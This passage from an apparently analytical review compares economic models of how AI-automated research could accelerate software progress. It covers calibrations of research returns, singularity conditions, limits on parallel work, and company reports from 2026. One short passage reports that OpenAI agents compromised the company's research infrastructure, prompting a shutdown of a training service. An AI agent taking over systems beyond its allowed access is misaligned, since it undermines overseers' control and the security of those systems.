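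Different definitions don't fully explain the gap at the top of the range, since Cunningham and colleagues describe both the tenfold estimate and a 3.5-fold estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker as covering the entire training process.

The grid also leaves out much of the uncertainty about inputs. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing the three middle efficiency rates by 0.21 gives returns of 4.4 to 5.7. Those values would be right only if a typical researcher elsewhere contributed as much to frontier models as one at a leading company.

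### Shared data

Several estimates are close to 1 partly because they use the same data. Ho and colleagues estimate a 2.7-fold gain a year for language models, and Cunningham and colleagues base their threefold rate on that estimate. Ho and Whitfill use almost the same rate for OpenAI, and Tadepalli gives the 2.7-fold estimate a sixth of the weight in his average.

An error in this rate would affect all three calibrations. If efficiency had grown 1.5-fold a year (the lower end of the updated interval around the estimate), Cunningham and colleagues' r would fall from 1.00 to 0.37, and Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.35. Tadepalli's would fall only from 1.07 to 0.96, because half of his average comes from inference prices.

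The staffing data overlap too. Tadepalli's 0.86 combines Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for OpenAI with a rate of about 0.88 that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues took from Epoch AI's data on AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues also use the Epoch AI data, along with Whitfill and Wu's headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also give a growth rate of 110% a year for software researchers, but they inferred it from their own calibration rather than measuring it.

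Computer vision plays a similar role in the older estimates. Both Forethought calibrations start from Erdil and colleagues' result for that field, and progress in image recognition makes up a sixth of Tadepalli's average. Only the chess estimate shares neither its efficiency record nor its measure of research effort with any other estimate compared here.

Several of the papers also share authors. Whitfill is an author of both calibrations that use company inputs and put r at or just below one, and Davidson is an author of three of the other calibrations. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups with separate data would be.

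### What explains the spread

Different definitions explain most of the spread in r. In the grid, the largest differences come from whether efficiency includes gains that depend on scale and whether it includes post-training. Under Ho and Whitfill's weights, r changes by another factor of three depending on whether compute grows along with labour. When all inputs grow, the three estimates based on AI company inputs range only from 0.80 to 1.00.

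Using different data to measure the same quantity usually makes less difference. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted authors and got 1.44, while Ho and Whitfill counted papers and got 1.26. The gap for language models is larger, 1.89 versus 0.96, partly because papers and company inputs measure the work of different people.

Judgement matters most when modellers adapt an estimate to fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill's own correction lowers their estimate for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments, a smaller cut of a quarter for experimental compute and a doubling for capability, would instead raise it from 0.96 to 1.44. Both calculations use the same historical growth rates, so measuring those rates more precisely would not settle this disagreement.

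The choice of equation has less effect on r, because most of these calibrations use the Jones equation and the growth-ratio shortcut. It has a much larger effect on speed. Suppose a company suddenly has 1,000 times as much research labour and lambda is 0.6. If labour is the only input, progress becomes 63 times as fast. If compute is an equally weighted input and stays fixed, progress becomes 8 times as fast with a Cobb-Douglas function, 4 times as fast with a CES function whose rho is −0.2, and 1.5 times as fast if rho is −1. Lambda/beta is the same in all four cases.

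By comparison, in the earlier example with beta at one, raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 only about doubled the first year's efficiency gain. The effect of r grows over time, but a ceiling on research effort can end an acceleration before that effect becomes large.

In models of the whole economy, r can predict speed even less well. *GATE* has the lowest default returns to software research in the comparison, yet its simulated economy grows by 23% in 2027, mainly because of investment in chips.

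## When the choice of equation matters more than the fitted numbers

Two equations can give the same results for every past observation but different forecasts for automated research. Suppose a field doubled its research staff every year for five years, a 32-fold increase, and one modeller fits the Jones equation to the record with a lambda of 0.6. Another uses the same equation but assumes the field can use at most 100 times its original staff. Staff never reached that limit, so both versions fit the record equally well, and better data from the same years would not help choose between them.

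AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000. Under the plain Jones equation, progress becomes 63 times as fast. With the limit, useful labour rises only from 32 to 100 times the original staff, so progress becomes only twice as fast. Lowering lambda to 0.4 in the plain equation would reduce the speed-up from 63 times to 16 times, a smaller reduction than the limit causes.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

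Ord questions a different part of the standard model, the assumption that progress depends on a power of A. Under full automation, the Jones equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1 + lambda − beta), so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is true only because the equation is a power law. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log A

The growth rate of A is log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than exponentially. But A stays finite at every date. Its logarithm grows exponentially, which is called double exponential growth.

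The test for a singularity adds up waiting times. For any equation dA/dt = f(A) in which f(A) stays positive:

1. At level A, progress has speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A).
2. Adding these times from the starting level to a higher level gives the time needed to get there.
3. Now raise the higher level without limit. If the total time approaches a finite number, A becomes infinite at that date. If the total keeps growing without limit, A never becomes infinite.

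For example, if f(A) is A² and A starts at one, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. If f(A) is A log A (with natural logarithms) and A starts at two, the first three doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units. Doublings keep getting shorter, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. A thousand doublings take 6.9 units and a million take 13.8.

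Ord suggests that this equation could arise if each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. He accepts that such cases are rare under continuous equations. Even A × (log A)² produces a singularity, and duplicated work or harder problems could easily bring growth back to exponential or below.

The next table compares two invented equations that would be hard to tell apart using past data. In both, efficiency initially triples each year. The growth rate in log points is 1.10 × A^0.1 under the power law and 1.10 × (1 + 0.1 × ln A) under the logarithmic equation.

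| Gain in efficiency | Time under the power law | Time under the logarithmic equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.87 years | 1.89 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5 years | 4.8 years |
| A million-fold | 6.8 years | 7.9 years |
| A trillion-fold | 8.5 years | 12.1 years |
| Infinite | 9.1 years | Never |

The two equations reach a tenfold gain about five days apart. By the time the power law gives infinite efficiency, the logarithmic equation gives about a 29-million-fold gain.

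### The time for one round of improvement

Both equations treat every gain as immediately available for further research. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a better system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time".

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot become infinite by then, however large the gains are. For example, if A rises by A² each round, its growth is double exponential, although the same function gives a singularity in continuous time.

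A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. The total is finite if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, but grows without limit if it takes 1/n years. The gains per round hardly matter and can even shrink, provided that A still grows without limit. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and so on, so the total approaches four years.

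Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades.

Setting a minimum length for each round changes the forecast a great deal. Suppose each round doubles efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would happen within five years. If no round can take less than a month, rounds reach that length after about 50 months. Efficiency then grows about 4,000-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the start, but the growth rate stops rising. After five years, there have been about 27 rounds, and efficiency has risen roughly 130 million-fold.

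Ord finds it plausible that growth accelerates as AI replaces slower human steps, settles into a much faster exponential, and then levels off as AI approaches a limit on what it can achieve. The way Davidson and Houlden account for retraining doesn't capture the middle stage, because it lets software gains shorten training runs by as much as an acceleration requires.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a delay directly into a growth equation. His model has a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease, which compares AI's contribution to later research with how quickly that research gets harder. If the number, R, is above one, a small extra gain in capability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. But these extra gains can grow no faster than

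ln R / delay

With an R of 2 and a delay of six months, they at most double every six months, no matter how much research capacity the company adds. As AI approaches the limit of its current methods, R falls below one again, so the acceleration is temporary unless a new approach raises that limit.

Burtsev does not fit the feedback parameters to data, because nobody has measured them, but they strongly affect his simulations. Raising AI's maximum contribution to later research from 3 to 15, with everything else unchanged, shortens the time between two illustrative capability levels from about 12 years to less than six months.

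His model also allows several companies to cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose two identical companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, for a joint number of 1.1. A calibration that used only one company's internal feedback would wrongly predict that progress fades.

### Work that researchers cannot do at the same time

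Extra researchers may also be of little use within a single round. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts making goods with making discoveries. A factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can build twice as many robots by doing everything twice, but a laboratory that does everything twice learns almost nothing extra. To benefit from extra researchers, the laboratory has to divide the research into different useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

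A lambda below one allows for some duplicated work, but it still lets a large enough workforce make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. Even an unlimited number of today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not remove the wait within each run. A million AI researchers would also have to choose different lines of work, learn from one another's results and fit their findings together. They could not avoid these limits by trying every possible model at once, because storing all possible models with ten trillion parameters would take a structure far larger than the observable universe, even if each parameter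 could only be zero or one.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let people or AIs divide and coordinate research. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to a factory at once, for example, and software for teams of AI agents lets a project use more compute. Useful research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(E, P)

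E is the research effort available and P is the most that current methods can use at once. To put this into the Jones equation, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises P by q doublings. AI doing all the research on fixed hardware raises E by one doubling, so if P is the limit or becomes one, the condition for lasting acceleration changes from r > 1 to

r × min(1, q) > 1

If q is at least one, the usual result holds. With an r of 1.5 and a q of 0.8, the product is 1.2, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At the same r, growth settles at a constant rate if q is two-thirds and fades if q is lower. These are essentially Trammell's cases in the notation of the Jones equation. For progress to accelerate, q would have to be above about 0.93 with Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07, but only above about 0.53 with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 from language-model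 papers.

No one has estimated q, and Trammell says it has barely been studied. He relies on examples and general reasoning, and thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them in parallel. If so, historical growth rates contain almost no information about P, just as the record in the opening example contained none about the limit on staff. An estimate of r below one still predicts that progress will fade on fixed inputs, but an estimate above one no longer establishes that it will accelerate.

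The limit could also be very high. AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that automation could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Copies of one model tend to share biases, which makes a large team less useful, but he expects better training to reduce this problem eventually. AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter, without adding researchers. He still considers a technological explosion probable once AI automates research. He mainly disputes how far existing estimates support it and its timing.

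### Jones and CES forms with fixed compute

The CES function combines research inputs at one moment, while the Jones equation describes how the resulting discoveries affect later research. They are therefore not rival models, although debates over fixed hardware sometimes treat them that way. The ceiling that a CES function can place on research output when hardware is fixed does not by itself determine whether progress will accelerate, because better algorithms may allow more experiments on the same chips.

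A model can contain both. Suppose each doubling of efficiency brings x doublings of AI labour and y doublings of useful experiments. With a Cobb-Douglas function and a labour weight of a, progress accelerates if

r × [a × x + (1 − a) × y] > 1

With any sigma below one, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines the result, and the condition becomes

r × min(x, y) > 1

The table shows the value that r must exceed for lasting acceleration, with equal weights on labour and experiments.

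| Doublings of AI labour (x) | Doublings of experiments (y) | Cobb-Douglas | Sigma below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | No value is enough |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

With an r of 1.2, progress in the last row accelerates under Cobb-Douglas but eventually slows under the other form. Both forms predict the same acceleration at the start because their weights match at today's mix of inputs. Their predictions diverge only as labour outgrows experiments, and sigma affects how soon they do. In the third row, where labour and experiments grow together as in Davidson's case, the choice of equation makes no difference.

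Neither x nor y has a good historical estimate. Other fields provide no evidence about x, because their discoveries rarely enlarge the research workforce. The disagreement over near-frontier experiments leaves y unsettled.

### The case for the simple power law

Despite these problems, the power law is practical because it needs little data to calibrate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calibrates it with only two growth rates, and even these are hard to measure. A model with a minimum generation time and a limit on parallel work has more parameters, and there is no data to estimate them.

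Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have also checked the Jones equation in industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. Research productivity fell in those industries, which supports a beta above zero but provides little evidence about the effects of sudden increases in labour. In the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, research input rose only about 30-fold over 66 years.

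A model that predicts a singularity can still be useful because, as Ord points out, its curve could describe AI progress well over many orders of magnitude before some limit stopped it. The earlier comparison supports this, since the power law and the logarithmic equation reach a thousandfold gain only three months apart. The argument is stronger for efficiency than for labour, because efficiency moves beyond its historical range gradually, and modellers have time to notice that an equation is failing. Full automation, however, could multiply research labour a thousandfold almost at once.

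Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not assuming that the elasticities in their feedback loop are constant, so their condition applies only to a given moment. One link looks stable, at least for training compute, because benchmark capability has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude.

### Data that could distinguish the equations

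More growth data of the usual kind would not help much. Whether an equation leads to a singularity depends on its behaviour at every level of A, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation's form. In the invented comparison above, the power law has a constant exponent of 1.10, while the corresponding elasticity under the logarithmic equation falls from 1.10 to 1.06 over a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Existing estimates are far too imprecise to detect that difference.

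The scale of measurement also affects how growth appears. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Switching from A to log A can change whether growth appears faster than exponential, although it does not create or remove a singularity. Other measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite time horizon, for example, would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, not unlimited intelligence.

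Experiments could provide better evidence about parallel work. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. With a lambda of 0.6 and no limit on how many agents can work usefully at once, going from 100 agents to 10,000 would make progress 16 times as fast. If the limit were 1,000, progress would be only four times as fast. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily researchers can raise the limit. The fixed period matters because a longer test would mix the effects of crowding with the effects of the remaining problems getting harder.

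The history of a research problem could also show whether its solutions had to come in order. Separate teams could have found independent improvements at the same time, but more researchers would have helped less if each improvement was valuable only after earlier ones. METR (2026) has begun to classify the record-setting entries in a public contest to train NanoGPT faster. It records how much expertise each idea required and whether contestants invented, adapted or imported it. For example, the Muon optimiser, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, came from the contest, while the Flash Attention 3 software library came from outside. But these categories do not show whether a record depended on earlier ones.

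Retraining models with improvements removed or reordered would test this more directly. The overlapping gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are already weak evidence of such dependence.

The most useful evidence on generation time would come from AI companies. Ord proposes requiring them to report how long their development cycles take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Doubling time is not a substitute, because if each cycle brings a much larger gain than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every cycle still takes six months.

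## Whether data from before automation can describe research after it

Almost all the data behind these calibrations come from years when people did nearly all AI research. To apply them to a period when AI does the research, a modeller has to assume that AI labour enters the equation as human labour did:

g_A = theta × F(L + X, C)^lambda / A^beta

Here L is human labour, X is AI labour counted in equivalent human researchers, C is experimental compute, and the function F combines them into research effort. Theta, lambda, beta and F must stay the same while X grows from almost nothing to nearly the whole workforce.

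Cunningham and colleagues make a slightly more general assumption. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, and assume that all three interact with existing algorithms in the same way. This lets them use past data on human researchers to predict the effect of AI labour.

The assumption can hold even if AI is worse at research than people. If each AI system always did a tenth as much research as a person, progress would be slower but r would be the same. The assumption fails if that ratio changes in ways the model doesn't include as AI improves, or if adding AI labour changes lambda or beta.

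### The case for using the old data

Beta is the parameter most likely to stay the same. It describes how hard the remaining improvements are to find, which may not depend on who is looking. If people have already found the easy ways to reduce training compute, automated researchers can't find them again. Lambda is less certain to stay the same because it partly reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Copies of one AI model might duplicate more work because they produce similar ideas, or less because they can share results instantly.

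There was also no better data before 2026, because no company had published a record of research in which AI did a large share of the work. People who forecast without calibrating a model still have to assume that something about the past will continue, and they often don't say what. A conditional forecast, such as "progress will accelerate if AI labour works like human labour and r is above one", makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can replace the ones they reject.

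Modellers may be able to avoid part of the assumption. Cunningham and colleagues think no one understands how people, AI and compute combine in research, because the answer depends on how AI differs from people and how much extra intelligence helps. But their condition for acceleration depends only on the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gets slightly better. Companies could measure this repeatedly without knowing the full relationship between people, AI and compute.

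### Inputs far beyond the observed range

Ho and Whitfill point out that economists designed the Jones equation for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research inputs would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Even the data from AI companies cover a much narrower range. At the rate Ho and Whitfill use, OpenAI's headcount grew about 13-fold between 2022 and 2025. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers. Replacing 5,000 human researchers with that many would be a 4,000-fold increase.

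The equation could fail in either direction at that scale, but the best-understood reasons make estimates of r too high. Some research steps have to happen in order, so a huge workforce may get less from each extra researcher than a small one. Work that still needs humans can also slow down the work that AI does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as AI wrote more of the code. Until AI can take over such work too, extra AI labour adds less than past data on extra staff would suggest.

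### More capable researchers

Research labour grew in the past mainly because companies hired more people, whereas AI researchers would also become more capable. In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, one reader objected that there is almost no data on researchers with very different, superhuman abilities. Each new system might easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for all earlier researchers to find. If so, how hard people found it to make improvements would be a poor guide to what the system could find, and r would be higher than estimated.

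Davidson's answer was to convert ability into numbers of researchers in small steps. Suppose making researchers one standard deviation more productive has the same effect as tripling their number, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, a gain of between five and six standard deviations makes progress ten times as fast. The model treats that gain as equivalent to having about 500 times as many researchers.

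Davidson accepts that, in reality, there may be no number of average researchers who could match a genius. His model assumes that greater ability is equivalent to more researchers and that adding researchers keeps helping without limit. He says both assumptions are unrealistic and hopes that the two errors roughly cancel out.

The size of each step is uncertain too. Davidson's median parameters imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. When he recalculated the speedup from a survey of AI researchers and one of Greenblatt's estimates, he got 2.2 times. He concluded that he might have given capability too much weight, which would make his r too high. But the lower figure also seemed wrong to him, because it implied that doubling effective training compute would help less than running twice as many copies of the existing model.

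Estimates of r that ignore capability are probably too low, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Ho and Whitfill mention an effect in the other direction. If modellers measured progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, progress would probably look slower, and r would be lower.

### Accelerating growth and changing hardware

The growth-ratio shortcut stops working once progress accelerates, even if the Jones equation remains correct. Suppose lambda is 0.6 and beta is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Efficiency is tripling each year (1.10 log points), and its growth rate is itself doubling each year (0.69 log points). Research effort must then be growing by

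(0.69 + 0.5 × 1.10) / 0.6 = 2.07 log points a year

or about eightfold. The shortcut gives an r of 1.10/2.07, or 0.53, less than half the true value and on the wrong side of the threshold. A modeller who counted only human staff, growing by 0.86 log points a year, would get 1.28 from the same data. The shortcut therefore makes r too low during an acceleration, while leaving out AI labour makes it too high.

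Hardware also grew throughout the period the data covers. If past software gains depended on larger training runs, the estimate of r from this data is too high for a company with fixed hardware.

Companies would probably also change how they do research. A company with abundant AI labour and little new hardware might look for improvements that need few experiments, and past data would then understate what labour can achieve alone. Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt.

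### What companies reported in 2026

According to OpenAI, internal coding systems' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months, which shows how quickly research was changing. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. Researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's compute had grown significantly too.

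People still did almost all the high-level planning. Over six months, they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

Chan and colleagues report that AI was doing 26% of research work at Anthropic with at most high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% in March. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude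 model rated how far AI had automated them. AI worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of progress itself. Its main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

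METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Chan and colleagues note that Google also reports using AI in nearly all of its coding, technical design and work on research ideas, though the extent varies by task. This shows how widely Google uses AI, but not how much faster its research has become.

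### Whether these reports identify the parameters

None of these reports determines lambda, beta or r. If METR is right about the 80%, AI sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. In the Jones equation, this could mean 1.7 times as much research effort if lambda is 1, 2.4 times if it is 0.6, or 5.9 times if it is 0.3. No one has measured the increase in effort separately. A capability index also rises with training compute, so it does not directly measure algorithmic efficiency.

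OpenAI's count of agent hours doesn't solve the problem, because no one knows what an hour of agent work is worth. The table shows how much faster progress would be with agents than without them if lambda is 0.6.

| Value of a day of agent work | Total labour relative to staff alone | Speed-up if labour is the only input | Speed-up if labour has a one-third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human day | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
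| A tenth of a human day | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.06 |

Estimates of how labour affects overall progress differ just as widely. Anthropic thinks an uplift of about 40-fold would double the pace, which implies a labour exponent of 0.19, while Redwood Research thinks about fivefold would be enough, which implies an exponent of 0.43.

Anthropic's automation figures can replace time horizons in Tadepalli's calculation. The share of work that AI did not lead fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of 0.70 log points a year. His method implies a fall of 2.5 log points a year from software and compute together. With his other inputs unchanged, capability returns drop from 3.45 to 0.96, or to 1.6 if the whole fall in the share happened in the last three of those months. But the share depends on both how quickly staff handed work to AI and what AI could do, so it is a poor measure of capability.

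Beta is even harder to estimate. The clearest evidence would be how quickly progress slowed when research effort stopped growing, but AI labour and compute were growing rapidly in 2026.

OpenAI's safety restrictions came closer to an experiment. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. If OpenAI had also published how much research slowed, outsiders could have learned something about how much that research depends on compute.

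In August, it restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models. Compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Anyone running an experiment with limited compute would have to prevent researchers from shifting compute in a similar way.

### Experiments with compute and labour

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each makes. Random assignment would avoid a problem in data on companies' own choices, where the best researchers get the most compute. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, and ignoring duplicated work, a researcher with a tenth of the usual compute would work 4.6 times more slowly if compute's weight is two-thirds, and 2.2 times more slowly if it is one-third. An experiment could probably detect a difference that large.

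To estimate sigma, a company would have to vary labour by much more than tenfold, because a tenfold increase has nearly the same effect whether sigma is one or slightly below it. A company could not give a team a thousand times as many people, but it could use AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing to reduce costs. The experiment would then measure AI labour directly, so the company would not have to assume that AI labour works like human labour.

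Ho and Whitfill also want tests of how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier takes a full-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because the models themselves may be wrong. One reader of their proposal preferred to study what stops AI from automating research tasks, such as its need for too many examples or its inability to keep learning on the job.

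The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would be much cheaper. Modellers could use the answers to estimate lambda, but could hardly learn sigma from them. Suppose managers expect progress to be 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.25 times with twice the compute, and 1.5 times with both. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so lambda is the base-2 logarithm of 1.5, or 0.58. The answers about each input alone imply weights of 45% for labour and 55% for compute. With an independent estimate of r, a modeller could then calculate beta. The result would still depend on managers' judgement about a situation most have never seen.

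### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues also list data that companies could publish. The table shows what some of it would contribute to a calibration.

| Data | Use | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending on people, experiments and running AI researchers | Weights and growth rates for each input | Shares of spending equal weights only if companies minimise costs |
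| Total research spending and an index of input prices | A separate estimate of growth in research effort | No existing price index fits AI research |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human labour | Leaves out researchers elsewhere |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Recent growth in algorithmic efficiency | Some gains depend on scale |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several training scales | Likely progress on fixed hardware | Companies may find different algorithms once hardware is fixed |
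| Randomised trials of how much better models help researchers | Response of research effort to AI capability | The response may change with each new model |

The price index matters because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. Suppose a company's research spending quadruples in a year while the average price of its inputs falls by a quarter. Its research effort has then grown 5.3-fold. If efficiency tripled, r is 0.66, but it would appear to be 0.79 without the price correction.

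Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report measures like these to officials and independent auditors. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure. OpenAI supports a requirement to track progress publicly, and Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its figures.

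However, companies may have to leave some of the most useful data out of public reports. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Detailed figures on how a company divides its compute, and on which uses produce the most progress, could also help those developers.
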